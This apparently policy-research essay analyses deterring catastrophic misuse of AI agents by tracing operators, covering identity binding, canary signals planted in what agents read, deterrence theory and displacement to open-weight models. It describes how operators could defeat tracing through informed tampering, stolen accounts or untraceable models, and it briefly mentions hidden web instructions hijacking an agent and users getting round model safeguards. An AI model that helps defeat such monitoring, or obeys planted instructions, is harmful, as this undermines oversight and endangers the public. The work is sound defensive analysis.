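# Deterring catastrophic misuse of AI agents by tracing their operators

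## How an AI agent could be traced to its operator

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from a person, then plans and carries out the steps itself. It might browse websites, send messages, place phone calls, or write and run programs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their user, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded task. The operator is the person, group or state that gives an agent its goal and directs it. Most operators want help with office work or shopping. A few may want to cause mass casualties or cyber damage on a national scale, and deliberately using AI to do either is catastrophic misuse.

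Traceability is the ability to follow an agent's action back to its operator. One hope is that operators who expect investigators to find them will refrain from misuse, and Chan and colleagues write that attributing an agent's actions to a person or company can "disincentivize misuse". No study has measured that effect for AI agents, so the case for it depends on how well tracing could work, what theories of deterrence predict, and evidence from older kinds of crime and conflict.

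Concern about misuse has grown as AI models have become more capable. In the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report a steep rise in misuse, particularly in cyber attacks. They also report that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical skills that could be misused, and that users can consistently get around the models' safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Neither the benchmark scores nor these tests prove that a novice could build such a weapon with a model's help.

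### Four links between an attack and a punishment

Take a man who pays for access to a commercial AI model, connects it to hacking tools, and directs the resulting agent to break into a regional electricity company and switch off its substations. The company's engineers notice odd log-ins. Between that observation and a prison sentence lie four links:

- The session link runs from the harmful action to an agent session, meaning one continuous run of exchanges between the agent and the model behind it.
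- The account link runs from the session to a customer account at the vendor, the company that hosts the model.
- The identity link runs from the account to a real person or organisation.
- The punishment link runs from that person to a penalty that somebody can actually carry out, such as arrest and trial.

The chance of punishment is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier links held. If each of the four links holds nine times in ten, the operator has about a 66% chance of being punished (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If he lives in a country that hands over only one suspect in ten, the chance falls to about 7%, and even perfect technical tracing could not raise it above 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why improving one link can barely raise the chance of punishment. Most theories of deterrence start from the expected penalty, which is the probability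 of punishment multiplied by its severity.

Evidence for the session and account links often exists already, but it is split between parties who cannot see each other's records. The electricity company has source addresses and a list of strange requests, none of which identifies a vendor or an account. The vendor has detailed logs for every account but cannot tell from them which of its many simultaneous sessions is inside an electricity company. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap and illustrates it with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, and OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

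A watermark in generated text, or a "fingerprint" of the way a model answers questions, can show which model produced an output but not which account used it, because thousands of customers may share that model.

Chocron and colleagues concede that ordinary investigation, through platform records, payment trails and court orders, is good enough for single incidents, but argue that it cannot keep up with a large number of them. This argument is weaker for catastrophic misuse than for scams or spam, because any government would assign every investigator it needed after a national blackout. Investigators would lack time, however, if the agent were still working its way towards the substations.

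### Attaching an identity in advance

One way to make tracing more reliable is to establish who is responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which means authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent, to one running instance of it, or to its actions. The identity belongs to a legal entity, such as a person or a corporation, because the agent itself is not one. They compare this to the way a licence plate and registry link a car to a driver. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is good reason, much as internet providers give customer information to criminal investigators.

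In the electricity case, the vendor would have checked the man's identity when he opened his account, and anything his agent did through cooperating services would carry a tag that the police could use to find his name. This would mainly affect the identity link. Banks already verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer rules, so part of the necessary system exists.

Much of what tracing would require is missing. Chan and colleagues point out that some services know their users only by a pseudonym, and that no comparable system authenticates agents to one another or authenticates other parties who might be accountable for an agent, such as an insurer. Identity data attached to content can be removed. It is also unclear which actions would be useful to bind to an identity. Linking individual mouse clicks to a person is probably infeasible, so groups of actions may be a better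 unit. It is not settled who may ask an intermediary for a name, or on what grounds. Chan and colleagues also warn that identity binding could harm people who have done nothing wrong, since any store of identities is a target for thieves, and losing anonymity can endanger people or deter whistleblowers. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

They pair it with agent IDs, unique identifiers for individual running agents. If the man's agent divides the intrusion among several sub-agents, with one searching for passwords while another maps the network, an ID could tie all of them to the agent that created them, which an internet address cannot reliably do. However, thieves can steal or compromise IDs, and IDs help only where the services an agent interacts with recognise them.

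Legal scholars have proposed much the same requirement. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the term "thin identity" for tying every action of an AI to a human principal. They illustrate the difficulty with an imagined request to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Months later the FBI asks about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. Their remedy is a new kind of company, run by AIs but owned by identifiable humans, whose acts would be legally valid only with a digital certificate. That would make honest commerce easier to trace, but it would do less about sabotage, because an attack such as switching off a substation doesn't require a valid contract.

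Governments and companies have begun to build identification for ordinary agents. The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten principles, including traceable identity. Under this principle, each agent has a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that it cannot pass on. The identifiers should make it possible to check what an agent is, attribute its actions afterwards, and intervene when it malfunctions or does harm. Some of these methods are already used commercially. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its outgoing web requests so that websites can verify where they came from. Google Cloud binds an agent's credentials to the computing environment where it runs, so stolen credentials are useless elsewhere. In China, the internet regulator's 2026 guidance on agents calls for a central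 registration platform.

The same group reports that compliance with identification norms is uneven, and that some popular agent systems ignore the files in which websites post their rules for automated visitors. It considers permanent credentials impractical for agents that are created and destroyed within a short time. It also reports that tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour lag behind tools for identification, and that methods for assigning responsibility when an agent fails are at an early stage. According to the main report, adversaries can circumvent most methods of monitoring AI activity at large.

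Both proposals depend on operators cooperating or on services turning away agents that lack identification. A bank or marketplace could plausibly turn such agents away. This is much harder for an electricity company whose public servers also take traffic from people and ordinary software, which carry no agent ID, and a saboteur would send an agent without one.

### Tracing an agent that carries no identification

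Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no cooperation from the operator. An agent has to read its surroundings to act on them, and when a vendor hosts the model, what the agent reads usually ends up in the vendor's logs. An investigator can therefore plant a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and ask the vendor which session received it. The investigator is an authority with a verified, auditable relationship to the vendor, such as a police agency acting for the electricity company.

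The authority first chooses a secret set of signals and places them in material that the agent is about to read, such as a file listing on the company's server. If the authority cannot reach the agent directly, it has to predict where the agent will go next and plant the signals there, and if the prediction is wrong, the trace fails. The authority then sends each participating vendor the signals and a narrow time window around the moment the agent read them. Each vendor searches only the sessions active in that window, keeps those that contain at least a set number of the signals, and ranks them for review. It can then warn, slow down or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for legal process. Unrelated customers' conversations stay inside the vendor.

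The simplest signal is a random string of characters, such as an invented reference number. It works almost perfectly against an operator who makes no effort to hide. In tests, the researchers recovered every code they had planted in a conversation and every random identifier in a server's responses, as long as the text reached the model. In web tests where pages went through ordinary processing before reaching the model, the best-placed visible codes got through more than 60% of the time even under the harshest processing.

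An operator attacking a power grid has good reason to hide, and deliberate tampering destroys exact strings. For such operators, the researchers instead use properties of meaning or style, such as the purpose, layout or tone of a page, which a trained classifier can recognise in the vendor's logs. Any single property is common, so the evidence comes from the combination. The authority draws *k* properties at random from a list of *n* and keeps the draw secret, and the vendor declares a match when a session shows at least *m* of them. With 30 properties and five drawn, there are 142,506 possible combinations. The researchers also choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so an operator who removes them damages the attack.

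The method was tested in three settings. For conversations, 200,000 synthetic exchanges were generated. For web browsing, 10,000 real pages from a public archive were marked and compared with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For cyber attacks, an agent built on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, attempted fifteen purpose-made hacking exercises in which it had to find a hidden code. The results below are for five planted properties. A match required four of them in web and cyber sessions and three in conversations.

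| Setting | Found, no tampering | Found, operator tampers without knowing the list | Found, operator tampers and knows the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An informed operator can thus defeat the method most of the time in short conversations, at least with five properties; with nine, recovery under the same kind of tampering was 84.7%. Tampering also makes the agent worse at its task. The hacking agent solved 46% of its exercises on unmarked pages, 39% on pages with six planted properties, and 17% when the operator also tampered. With seven properties, it solved 31% without tampering and 9% with it. The researchers ran these trials at different settings from those in the table, and they caution that the results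 do not measure how much performance an operator loses for each drop in detection.

The false matches deserve more attention than the high success rates. If 100,000 sessions are active at the vendor when the agent reads the planted page, a 3.6% false match rate would flag about 3,600 innocent sessions along with the guilty one. The strictest cyber setting, which requires all seven planted properties to appear, found 96.9% of marked sessions with a 1.8% false match rate, which would still flag about 1,800 innocent sessions. Investigators could use these matches as a shortlist, but a match alone would be nowhere near enough to justify an arrest. The authority could plant a second, independent set of signals a few minutes later and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the errors were independent, doing this at the strictest setting would leave about 32 innocent sessions. The errors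 are probably not fully independent, since some sessions naturally show many of the properties, and Chocron and colleagues did not report a test of this two-step method.

The experiment has other limitations. The cyber false-match rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. In the web and cyber tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material and the researchers did not control for length, so some of the apparent success may be due to the classifier having more text. Most of the hacking exercises took two or three steps of reasoning, far fewer than a real intrusion into a grid. No commercial vendor searched its live logs.

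The method also depends on the vendor, which must host the model, keep logs that tie each call to an account, answer authorised requests faithfully and conceal them from the operator. Chocron and colleagues exclude compromised or colluding vendors, as well as models that operators run on their own machines. Because the electricity company does not know which vendor is involved, the authority would need working arrangements with every plausible one, including vendors in countries whose governments do not want to help. The researchers defend the narrow scope by arguing that the most capable agents usually depend on hosted models, even when the operators are malicious. That fairly describes current practice, though operators' habits might change if tracing became routine.

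### Where the chain breaks

The session link fails when no vendor is involved. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider's account, which leaves no vendor log to search, and these models are only months behind the leading closed ones. The link can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as the vendor having already deleted its logs.

Once the vendor has found the session, it can usually name the account, because its logs record the two together. But the account may not belong to the operator. A thief may be using it, or it may belong to a reseller that passes on access to its own clients. The vendor's records then lead to a victim or a business, and investigators have to start again with other people's logs. Chocron and colleagues describe a further case, in which hidden instructions on a web page redirect an honest person's agent. Tracing would then lead to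 that person instead of the attacker, even though it worked as designed. Attributing an attack to the wrong party is called misidentification, and it is a constant risk in a search that returns a list of candidates.

The identity link is only as reliable as the checks the vendor made when it opened the account, and identity binding would help most at that step. None of these techniques can help with the punishment link. A full name, a photograph and a home address are not enough to punish an operator if no court with jurisdiction over him will try him.

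### How tracing could prevent harm

Tracing can prevent an attack in three ways, which do not need the same links. One is deterrence by punishment, which prevents an act by making the actor expect to suffer for it. The man leaves the substations alone because he believes the police would find him and a court would imprison him. All four links have to hold well enough for that belief to be reasonable, and he has to know about them.

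Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making the actor expect it to fail. Here the man doesn't attempt the attack because he thinks the vendor would notice it and close his account before his agent made any progress. The threat of prison plays no part in his decision. Better locks on the substations would deter him in the same way, so tracing is only one of several sources of denial.

Interdiction is stopping an attack already in preparation. The vendor finds the session and suspends the account before the attack causes a blackout. This needs only the session and account links, not the attacker's name, and it works even on people whom no threat would deter. But it has to be fast. A prosecution can succeed years after the crime, while a suspension an hour after the blackout is too late to stop that attack, though it might prevent the next one. The canary method also needs an agent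 that somebody outside can observe. If an agent only helps its operator plan a biological attack, outsiders may be unable to observe it until it contacts a supplier. Until then, the vendor would have to catch it by monitoring its own users.

How much each of these can achieve depends on who the operator is. Criminals within reach of the law live where the police can arrest them, so every step from tracing to punishment can work. People in safe havens live in countries that will neither prosecute nor extradite them, so investigators may identify them with certainty and still be unable to arrest them. Attackers willing to die may be just as traceable but care little about punishment, since they don't expect to be alive for it, and some may even want to be publicly identified. An undeterrable actor is anyone whose decision no available threat of punishment would change, and a particular attacker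 who is willing to die may or may not be one.

States are the fourth kind of operator. A government can run capable models on its own computers, where no foreign vendor can monitor them, and no police force can arrest it. The penalties it could face are sanctions, exposure and retaliation. These depend on attribution, in which other governments judge who was responsible for an attack, and they may blame the wrong country.

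## What deterrence theory predicts for each kind of person

Whether a given chance of punishment deters someone depends on what they stand to gain. The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which treats crime as an ordinary choice. Becker argues that a person offends if they expect to gain more from the offence than from spending the same time and money on something else. Offenders have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker did not assume that offenders know the exact odds or calculate quickly.

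The value of an offence to the offender is

EU = P × U(Y − S) + (1 − P) × U(Y)

Here P is the probability of punishment, S is the punishment expressed as the sum he would pay to avoid it, and Y is what the offence brings him. Becker counts "psychic" income in Y as well as money, so Y can include revenge or excitement. U converts sums of money into how much he cares about them. If he is neutral towards risk, meaning he cares only about the average result, he offends when Y, counted as the gain over his best lawful alternative, is larger than P × S, the expected penalty.

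### A worked example

Suppose the man who breaks into the electricity company wants a ransom. The session link holds with probability 0.9, the account link 0.8, the identity link 0.7 and the punishment link 0.5. P is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.252. If he would pay $1 million to avoid the likely sentence, his expected penalty is $252,000. These numbers, like the other dollar amounts and probabilities for imaginary operators below, are invented for illustration.

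Perfect session tracing would raise P to 0.28 and the expected penalty to $280,000. An extradition treaty that raised the punishment link from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise P to 0.353 and the penalty to $353,000. The treaty does better partly because it is a larger improvement, but raising the punishment link by only 0.1 would still bring P to 0.302. Because the links multiply, the same increase raises P most when it is made to the weakest link.

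A man who expects to gain $270,000 would attack under the original odds but not once session tracing became perfect. A man expecting $320,000 would be deterred only after the treaty, and one expecting $600,000 would attack in every case. A small change in P therefore affects only people who were close to indifferent about attacking.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out a weakness of the product form in his review *Deterrence*. Each stage does its own harm to the offender, so equal changes at different stages need not deter equally. Someone who is arrested can lose his job and his family's good opinion before any court hears the case. Identification may do some of the same damage. If the extortionist thinks public exposure alone would cost him $100,000, the session, account and identity links add about $50,000 to his expected penalty (0.504 × $100,000), even if no court ever tries him.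 The harm from exposure depends on where he lives and what his neighbours think of his work.

### Why certainty usually counts for more than severity

In the eighteenth century, Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate punishment that is certain makes a stronger impression than a cruel one that might not come. Nagin largely agrees, but he narrows the claim to the certainty of being caught, which he argues deters people much more than the severity of the punishment does.

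Most of the evidence suggests that harsher punishment deters little crime. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, which meant much longer sentences, and researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offenders move to the adult courts at eighteen and face harsher punishment, yet offending fell at that age by only a tiny amount that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, as people facing 25 years or more for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people who were not. Nagin interprets these results as diminishing returns, where adding years to an already long sentence deters few additional people.

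More certain consequences deter better. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin draws a caution from this experiment that summaries often leave out, which is that a certain consequence must still be unpleasant, though it need not be severe. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), written for lawmakers by the research agency of the US Justice Department, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment, but the debtors paid because they faced jail if they didn't.

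Becker explained the pattern by offenders' attitudes to risk. If P rises by 10% and S falls by 10%, a risk-neutral offender faces almost the same expected penalty as before. Someone who dislikes risk would be deterred more by a rise in S than by an equal percentage rise in P, and the reverse is true of someone who prefers risk. Becker inferred that if offenders respond more to certainty, they must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they actually face. For example, ten years in prison may not seem twice as bad as five to someone who hardly thinks about his forties. Doubling his sentence would then add less to the threat than doubling his chance of receiving it.

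Becker cited early estimates from state crime data in support. Nagin considers that generation of studies unreliable because crime rates and punishment affect each other, and because the studies could not separate the effect of deterrence from the effect of locking people up. The later evidence on policing is much better, but applying it to tracing raises a problem.

Nagin distinguishes between police catching offenders after a crime and police discouraging crime by being present where it might happen. He attributes most of the deterrence to their presence. When a terrorism alert put more officers around the Mall in Washington, crime there fell. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is in sight, changed less. Nagin judges that strong evidence that catching offenders deters others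 is limited, and he doubts that better investigation raises the risk of arrest by much.

Tracing an agent after an attack improves investigation, and directing an agent from a desk looks more like fraud than street robbery. The closest equivalent to a police officer on the corner is a vendor who watches for misuse and visibly suspends accounts, which would discourage operators mainly by denial. So the finding that certainty deters supports monitoring by vendors more directly than tracing culprits afterwards. Better identification may still matter more for agents than it did for burglars, and studies of crime after offenders became easier to identify are directly relevant to that question.

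"Apprehension" includes arrest, the first step in the punishment link, so the finding does not extend to a hacker whom the police have named but cannot arrest.

### What people believe about the risk

The operator decides using their own estimate of P, which may be far from the true figure. Surveys that Nagin reviews find that people who think punishment is more certain report less offending, or less intention to offend. His longer 2013 review, as excerpted on the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), adds that novices and people who have never offended see more risk than experienced offenders do, and that avoiding arrest lowers a person's estimate.

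If every attack carried an independent 25% chance of punishment, about one attacker in eighteen would still get through ten attacks unpunished, and would have some reason to think they were too clever to catch. The most practiced attackers would then fear tracing least. In *On Deterrence*, Schubert and Mulvey suggest something similar about adolescents who offend often. Their perceived risk stayed flat over time, perhaps because experience had already brought it as low as it could go. Schubert and Mulvey suggest that some people may never perceive enough risk to restrain them.

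Secrecy makes deterrence harder. The canary method of Chocron and colleagues requires the vendor to hide a search from the operator, and a search cannot deter an operator who never learns of it. Vendors and police could keep individual traces secret while publicising the arrests that result. An exaggerated reputation for tracing might also deter novices for a while, until enough of them misused agents and found that tracing was less effective than they had believed.

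Raising perceived risk a little may also achieve nothing. One study that Nagin describes asked young American men how likely they were to go to jail for stealing a car. Their estimates rose an average of 5.2 percentage points when they became legal adults, but the researcher found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

### Conformists, deterrable people and incorrigible people

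Threats of punishment influence only some people. In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) asked 412 undergraduates whether they would drive home after drinking in a hypothetical scenario, and sorted them by their answers. "Acute conformists" would not offend regardless of the threat, for reasons such as conscience, and "incorrigible" people would offend despite it. Only the remaining group, whom he called deterrable, respond to changes in the certainty or severity of punishment.

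Pogarsky classed 62% of the students as deterrable and 8% as incorrigible. The study's official summary lists 21% as acute conformists, but it also lists 38% as unresponsive to threats, which would make the conformists about 30%. Past drunk driving was least common among the conformists and most common among the incorrigible.

These shares are a poor guide to catastrophic misuse. A large minority of students will consider driving after a few drinks, but almost everyone is an acute conformist about killing thousands of strangers. Threats matter only for the few who aren't, and nobody knows what share of them is deterrable rather than incorrigible. There is reason to expect a larger incorrigible share than among the students, because someone whose conscience doesn't rule out mass murder may also have unusual reasons to ignore the threat of prison.

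The categories do not seem to be fixed traits either. *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types* (Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr, 2018) applied Pogarsky's method to 428 convicted felons, using scenarios of drunk driving, aggravated assault and commercial robbery. The same person often fell into different categories for different crimes. That fits Becker's model, in which whether a person can be deterred depends on the particular gain and the penalties others can actually impose on him. A man who ignores every threat when he wants revenge on an employer might be quite cautious about stealing money.

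### The same tracing applied to different people

The table below keeps the session, account and identity links at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and changes only the operator's circumstances. The last column shows the result if all three links were perfect.

| Operator | Chance that a named person is punished | Punishment as he values it | Expected penalty now | Expected penalty with perfect tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
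| Criminal within reach of the law | 0.9 | $1,000,000 | $453,600 | $900,000 |
| Person in a safe haven | 0.02 | $1,000,000 | $10,080 | $20,000 |
| Attacker who expects to die | 0.9 | $50,000 | $22,680 | $45,000 |

Tracing nearly doubles the expected penalty for each kind of person. It helps most against the criminal within reach, because the others' expected penalties are very small and remain small after the increase.

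The person in a safe haven faces a low annual risk of arrest that may add up. If there is a 2% chance each year that he travels somewhere that will arrest him, or that his own government changes its mind, the chance over twenty years is about 33%. Investigators who have his name can wait. But this deters him only if he cares now about what may happen in fifteen years, and the risk-preferring offenders in Becker's account probably give such distant dangers little weight. A careful criminal can also move to a haven before he starts. His government might hand him over for fear of retaliation by other states, but that threat influences the government, not him. Vendors can close his account wherever he lives, so denial and interdiction apply to him as fully as to anyone else.

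For the attacker who expects to die, the table assumes a 5% chance that he will survive to be punished by a court, which reduces a $1 million penalty to an expected $50,000. He may fear other things, such as failure or reprisals against his family. If he wants fame, which Becker would count as psychic income, tracing can encourage him instead of deterring him. Suppose he values having his name attached to the attack at $100,000. Perfect tracing then raises his expected penalty by about $22,000 and the expected value of his fame by about $50,000, so the attack becomes more attractive. Identification encourages him whenever the fame it brings is worth more to him than the punishment it exposes him to. But he could publish a statement claiming the attack, in which case tracing would add nothing to his fame. The record of mass killers may show whether real attackers think this way.

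AI agents may change who attempts catastrophic attacks. Many past attacks required the attacker to be present and accept a high risk of death, which excluded people who wanted to live. Someone who can send an agent doesn't have to accept that risk. The new potential attackers would therefore include some people with a lot to lose, and tracing is more likely to deter them than it is to deter people who would have attacked anyway.

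### Punishment has a ceiling and harm does not

The heaviest penalty a court can impose is life imprisonment or, in some countries, death. A single murder can bring that penalty, and a person who kills ten thousand people can receive nothing worse. Shavell (2003) argues in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* that the effect of any sanction depends on how likely it is to be applied and how large it can feasibly be. When either is too low, he argues, the law should prevent the act itself. For example, if people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, fencing it off is better than fining them.

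The limit on how severe punishment can be leaves governments with little to adjust. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991) concludes that when the same enforcement can catch many kinds of offender, as a police patrol can, the best penalties rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts. Catastrophic misuse already warrants the maximum, so governments can strengthen the threat only by raising P, the probability of punishment. Since P cannot go above 1, the expected penalty can never exceed the worst punishment available.

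How much the ceiling on punishment matters depends on the attacker. Becker's rule compares the penalty with the offender's gain, not with the harm to others. A ten-year sentence may therefore deter an extortionist who wants $300,000, even if his attack would cost the country billions. The ceiling is a much bigger problem with someone whose satisfaction grows with the number of victims, because at some point his gain exceeds any punishment he could receive. And once any attacker has earned the maximum, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stop.

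A partial remedy in Shavell's analysis is to punish the dangerous act without waiting for harm. In his example, an act brings the actor a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If he pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. A penalty that is certain to follow the act deters him even if he has only 50 to lose.

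Tracing could make such penalties practical. Suppose the extortionist's attack has a 10% chance of success. If police investigate only successful attacks, his expected penalty at the outset is $25,200, a tenth of the earlier figure. If vendors trace attempts as reliably as successes, his expected penalty is $252,000. Criminal law already punishes attempts, so usually only detection is missing. Shavell warns, though, that authorities need good information about which acts are dangerous before they punish acts instead of harm. An agent probing an electricity company's network may belong to a criminal or to a security tester the company hired, and a vendor may see the same commands in both cases.

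### Changing the tool or changing the decision

All these calculations assume that the operator uses a model through which a vendor can trace him. He could instead run an open-weight model, which is weaker but which a vendor can't trace, or do nothing. For each model, he compares the chance of success times the prize with the chance of punishment times its severity.

Suppose that a hosted model gives his attack a 50% chance of success. If he uses it, his chance of being punished is 15% before vendors adopt tracing and 45% afterwards. If he uses the open-weight model, the chance is 10% in both periods, since police can still follow payments or catch him boasting. He considers the punishment as bad as losing $1 million. The effect of tracing depends on how good the open-weight model is and on the size of the prize.

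| Chance of success with the untraceable model | Prizes for which tracing makes him give up | Prizes for which he switches to the untraceable model | Prizes for which he keeps the hosted model anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300,000 to $900,000 | none | above $900,000 |
| 30% | $300,000 to about $333,000 | about $333,000 to $1.75 million | above $1.75 million |
| 45% | none | $1 million to $7 million | above $7 million |

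When the untraceable model is poor, tracing deters many would-be attackers. When it is nearly as good as the traceable one, tracing only makes them switch models, and in the bottom row anyone seeking a prize between about $222,000 and $1 million was already using the untraceable model. Tracing still does some good when people switch, because their chance of success falls, from 50% to 30% in the middle row.

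Tracing alone gives a person who ignores punishment no reason to leave the better hosted model. He switches to an open-weight model only if vendors use what they find to suspend so many accounts that he is less likely to succeed with the hosted one.

The gap between open-weight and closed models therefore matters, and several groups have measured it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) gives the latest figure. The strongest open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its earlier internal tests. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as one from the previous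 November on long exercises against simulated networks.

Across general abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other estimates are somewhat longer. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 still had significantly weaker cyber capabilities than the strongest closed American models.

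The lag in months is not a direct measure of an attacker's chance of success, which depends on whether the model he can download is good enough for his plan. Sometimes it clearly is. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working one-click attacks for about $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, and that their safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to them. An operator whom a hosted model keeps refusing may therefore get further with an open-weight model, even if it is nominally weaker.

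An attacker can also avoid tracing by waiting, perhaps half a year, for an open-weight model with an ability that only hosted models have now. In cyber attacks, waiting puts the attacker at a disadvantage, since defenders can use the newer models in the meantime to find and repair weaknesses. This is less true of biological weapons. If a model's advice is enough to help somebody make a pathogen, it will still be enough six months later, and defences such as vaccines take far longer to prepare than a software patch.

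Running a large open-weight model may also mean renting servers, which leaves a payment trail. Attackers who want to avoid that need a model that fits on their own machine. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the best AI by a year or less.

Offenders do not always move their crimes elsewhere when enforcement increases. Nagin describes a review of nine evaluations of "hot spot" policing, which concentrates officers on the few addresses that produce much of a city's crime. Seven found significant reductions, and the review found no material movement of crime to the surrounding streets. Many of those offenders were presumably taking an opportunity in front of them. A novice who asks a popular chatbot for help with an attack may be similarly opportunistic and drop the idea when it becomes risky. Somebody planning to black out a region has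 already accepted a great deal of trouble, and downloading a different model would add little to it.

### How much risk is left

Suppose that over ten years 1,000 people would try to use AI agents for serious attacks. Of these, 990 are deterrable and mostly want money, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps because an attack spreads further than intended. The other ten are undeterrable and want a catastrophe, and each has a 4% chance of causing one. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.099 from the larger group and 0.4 from the ten, or 0.499 in total. If tracing deters nine in ten of the deterrable people, the number of attackers falls by 89%, but the expected number of catastrophes falls by only 18%, to about 0.41.

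If the ten are just as determined but mostly incompetent, with a 0.1% chance each, they contribute 0.01 and the total is 0.109. The same tracing now cuts the total to about 0.02, a reduction of 82%. In both cases, the percentage reduction equals the share of the risk that comes from deterrable people, multiplied by the proportion of them who give up. Displacement shrinks the reductions to about 12% and 57% if half of the people who would have given up switch to an open-weight model instead, and are 60% as likely to cause a catastrophe with it.

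It is hard to say which case is closer to reality. People who commit crimes for money gain little from mass death, which suggests that most of the danger comes from the few who want it. But the skills needed for a very large attack take years to acquire, and people who have them often have careers and families to lose. AI could weaken this second argument by giving those skills to people who have neither a career nor a family.

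In the first case, the number of criminals deterred would be a poor measure of safety. Stopping three of the ten undeterrable operators would prevent 0.12 expected catastrophes, while deterring all 891 others would prevent only 0.089. But vendors can stop the undeterrable operators only if those operators use hosted models, and an attacker who cares only about success has reason to stop using them once suspension becomes likely enough.

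## Deterring states when the attacker is uncertain

Since no court can punish a government that directs an AI agent, the threat has to come from other governments, through retaliation, sanctions or exposure. Courts sentence convicted criminals as a matter of routine, but a government that has identified its attacker still has to decide whether responding is worth the harm to itself. Sanctions also hurt the victim's own companies, exposure can reveal how its spies identified the attacker, and retaliation can start a war. NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) describes a hypothetical dispute between the United States and China in which a cyberattack on Washington's power grid causes blackouts during a heat wave, and several people die. The president orders a missile strike on a Chinese military computer facility, which kills two dozen programmers and brings the countries close to open conflict.

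The response need not resemble the attack. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* compares this to land warfare, where a state may answer an attack with its navy or air force as well as its army. War on the Rocks' *In Search of Cyber Deterrence* (2015) describes an order by President Obama that let the Treasury impose sanctions on anyone who launched cyberattacks on the United States. Such measures widen the choice of penalties, but they don't help a victim that is unsure whom to punish.

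Becker's approach would account for uncertainty about the attacker by multiplying the penalty by the chance of blaming the right state. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use game theory to show that this leaves out how suspects affect one another. How strongly a victim suspects one state depends on how much it suspects the others, so one state's readiness to attack changes every other state's risk of being blamed.

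### One defender and several suspects

Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal representing everything it knows about the possible attack, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. The signal is noisy, meaning the same evidence can follow an attack by one state, an attack by another, or no attack. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

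An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so *x* is the gain as a fraction of the loss from retaliation. The defender gains *y* from retaliating against the guilty state. If it retaliates against an innocent one, it still gains *y* but loses 1, which leaves it worse off than if it had done nothing. The defender therefore retaliates against a state when it thinks the probability that the state is guilty is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure.

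An attacker compares its gain with the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. It attacks when

x > Σ (π<sub>attack</sub> − π<sub>no attack</sub>) × r

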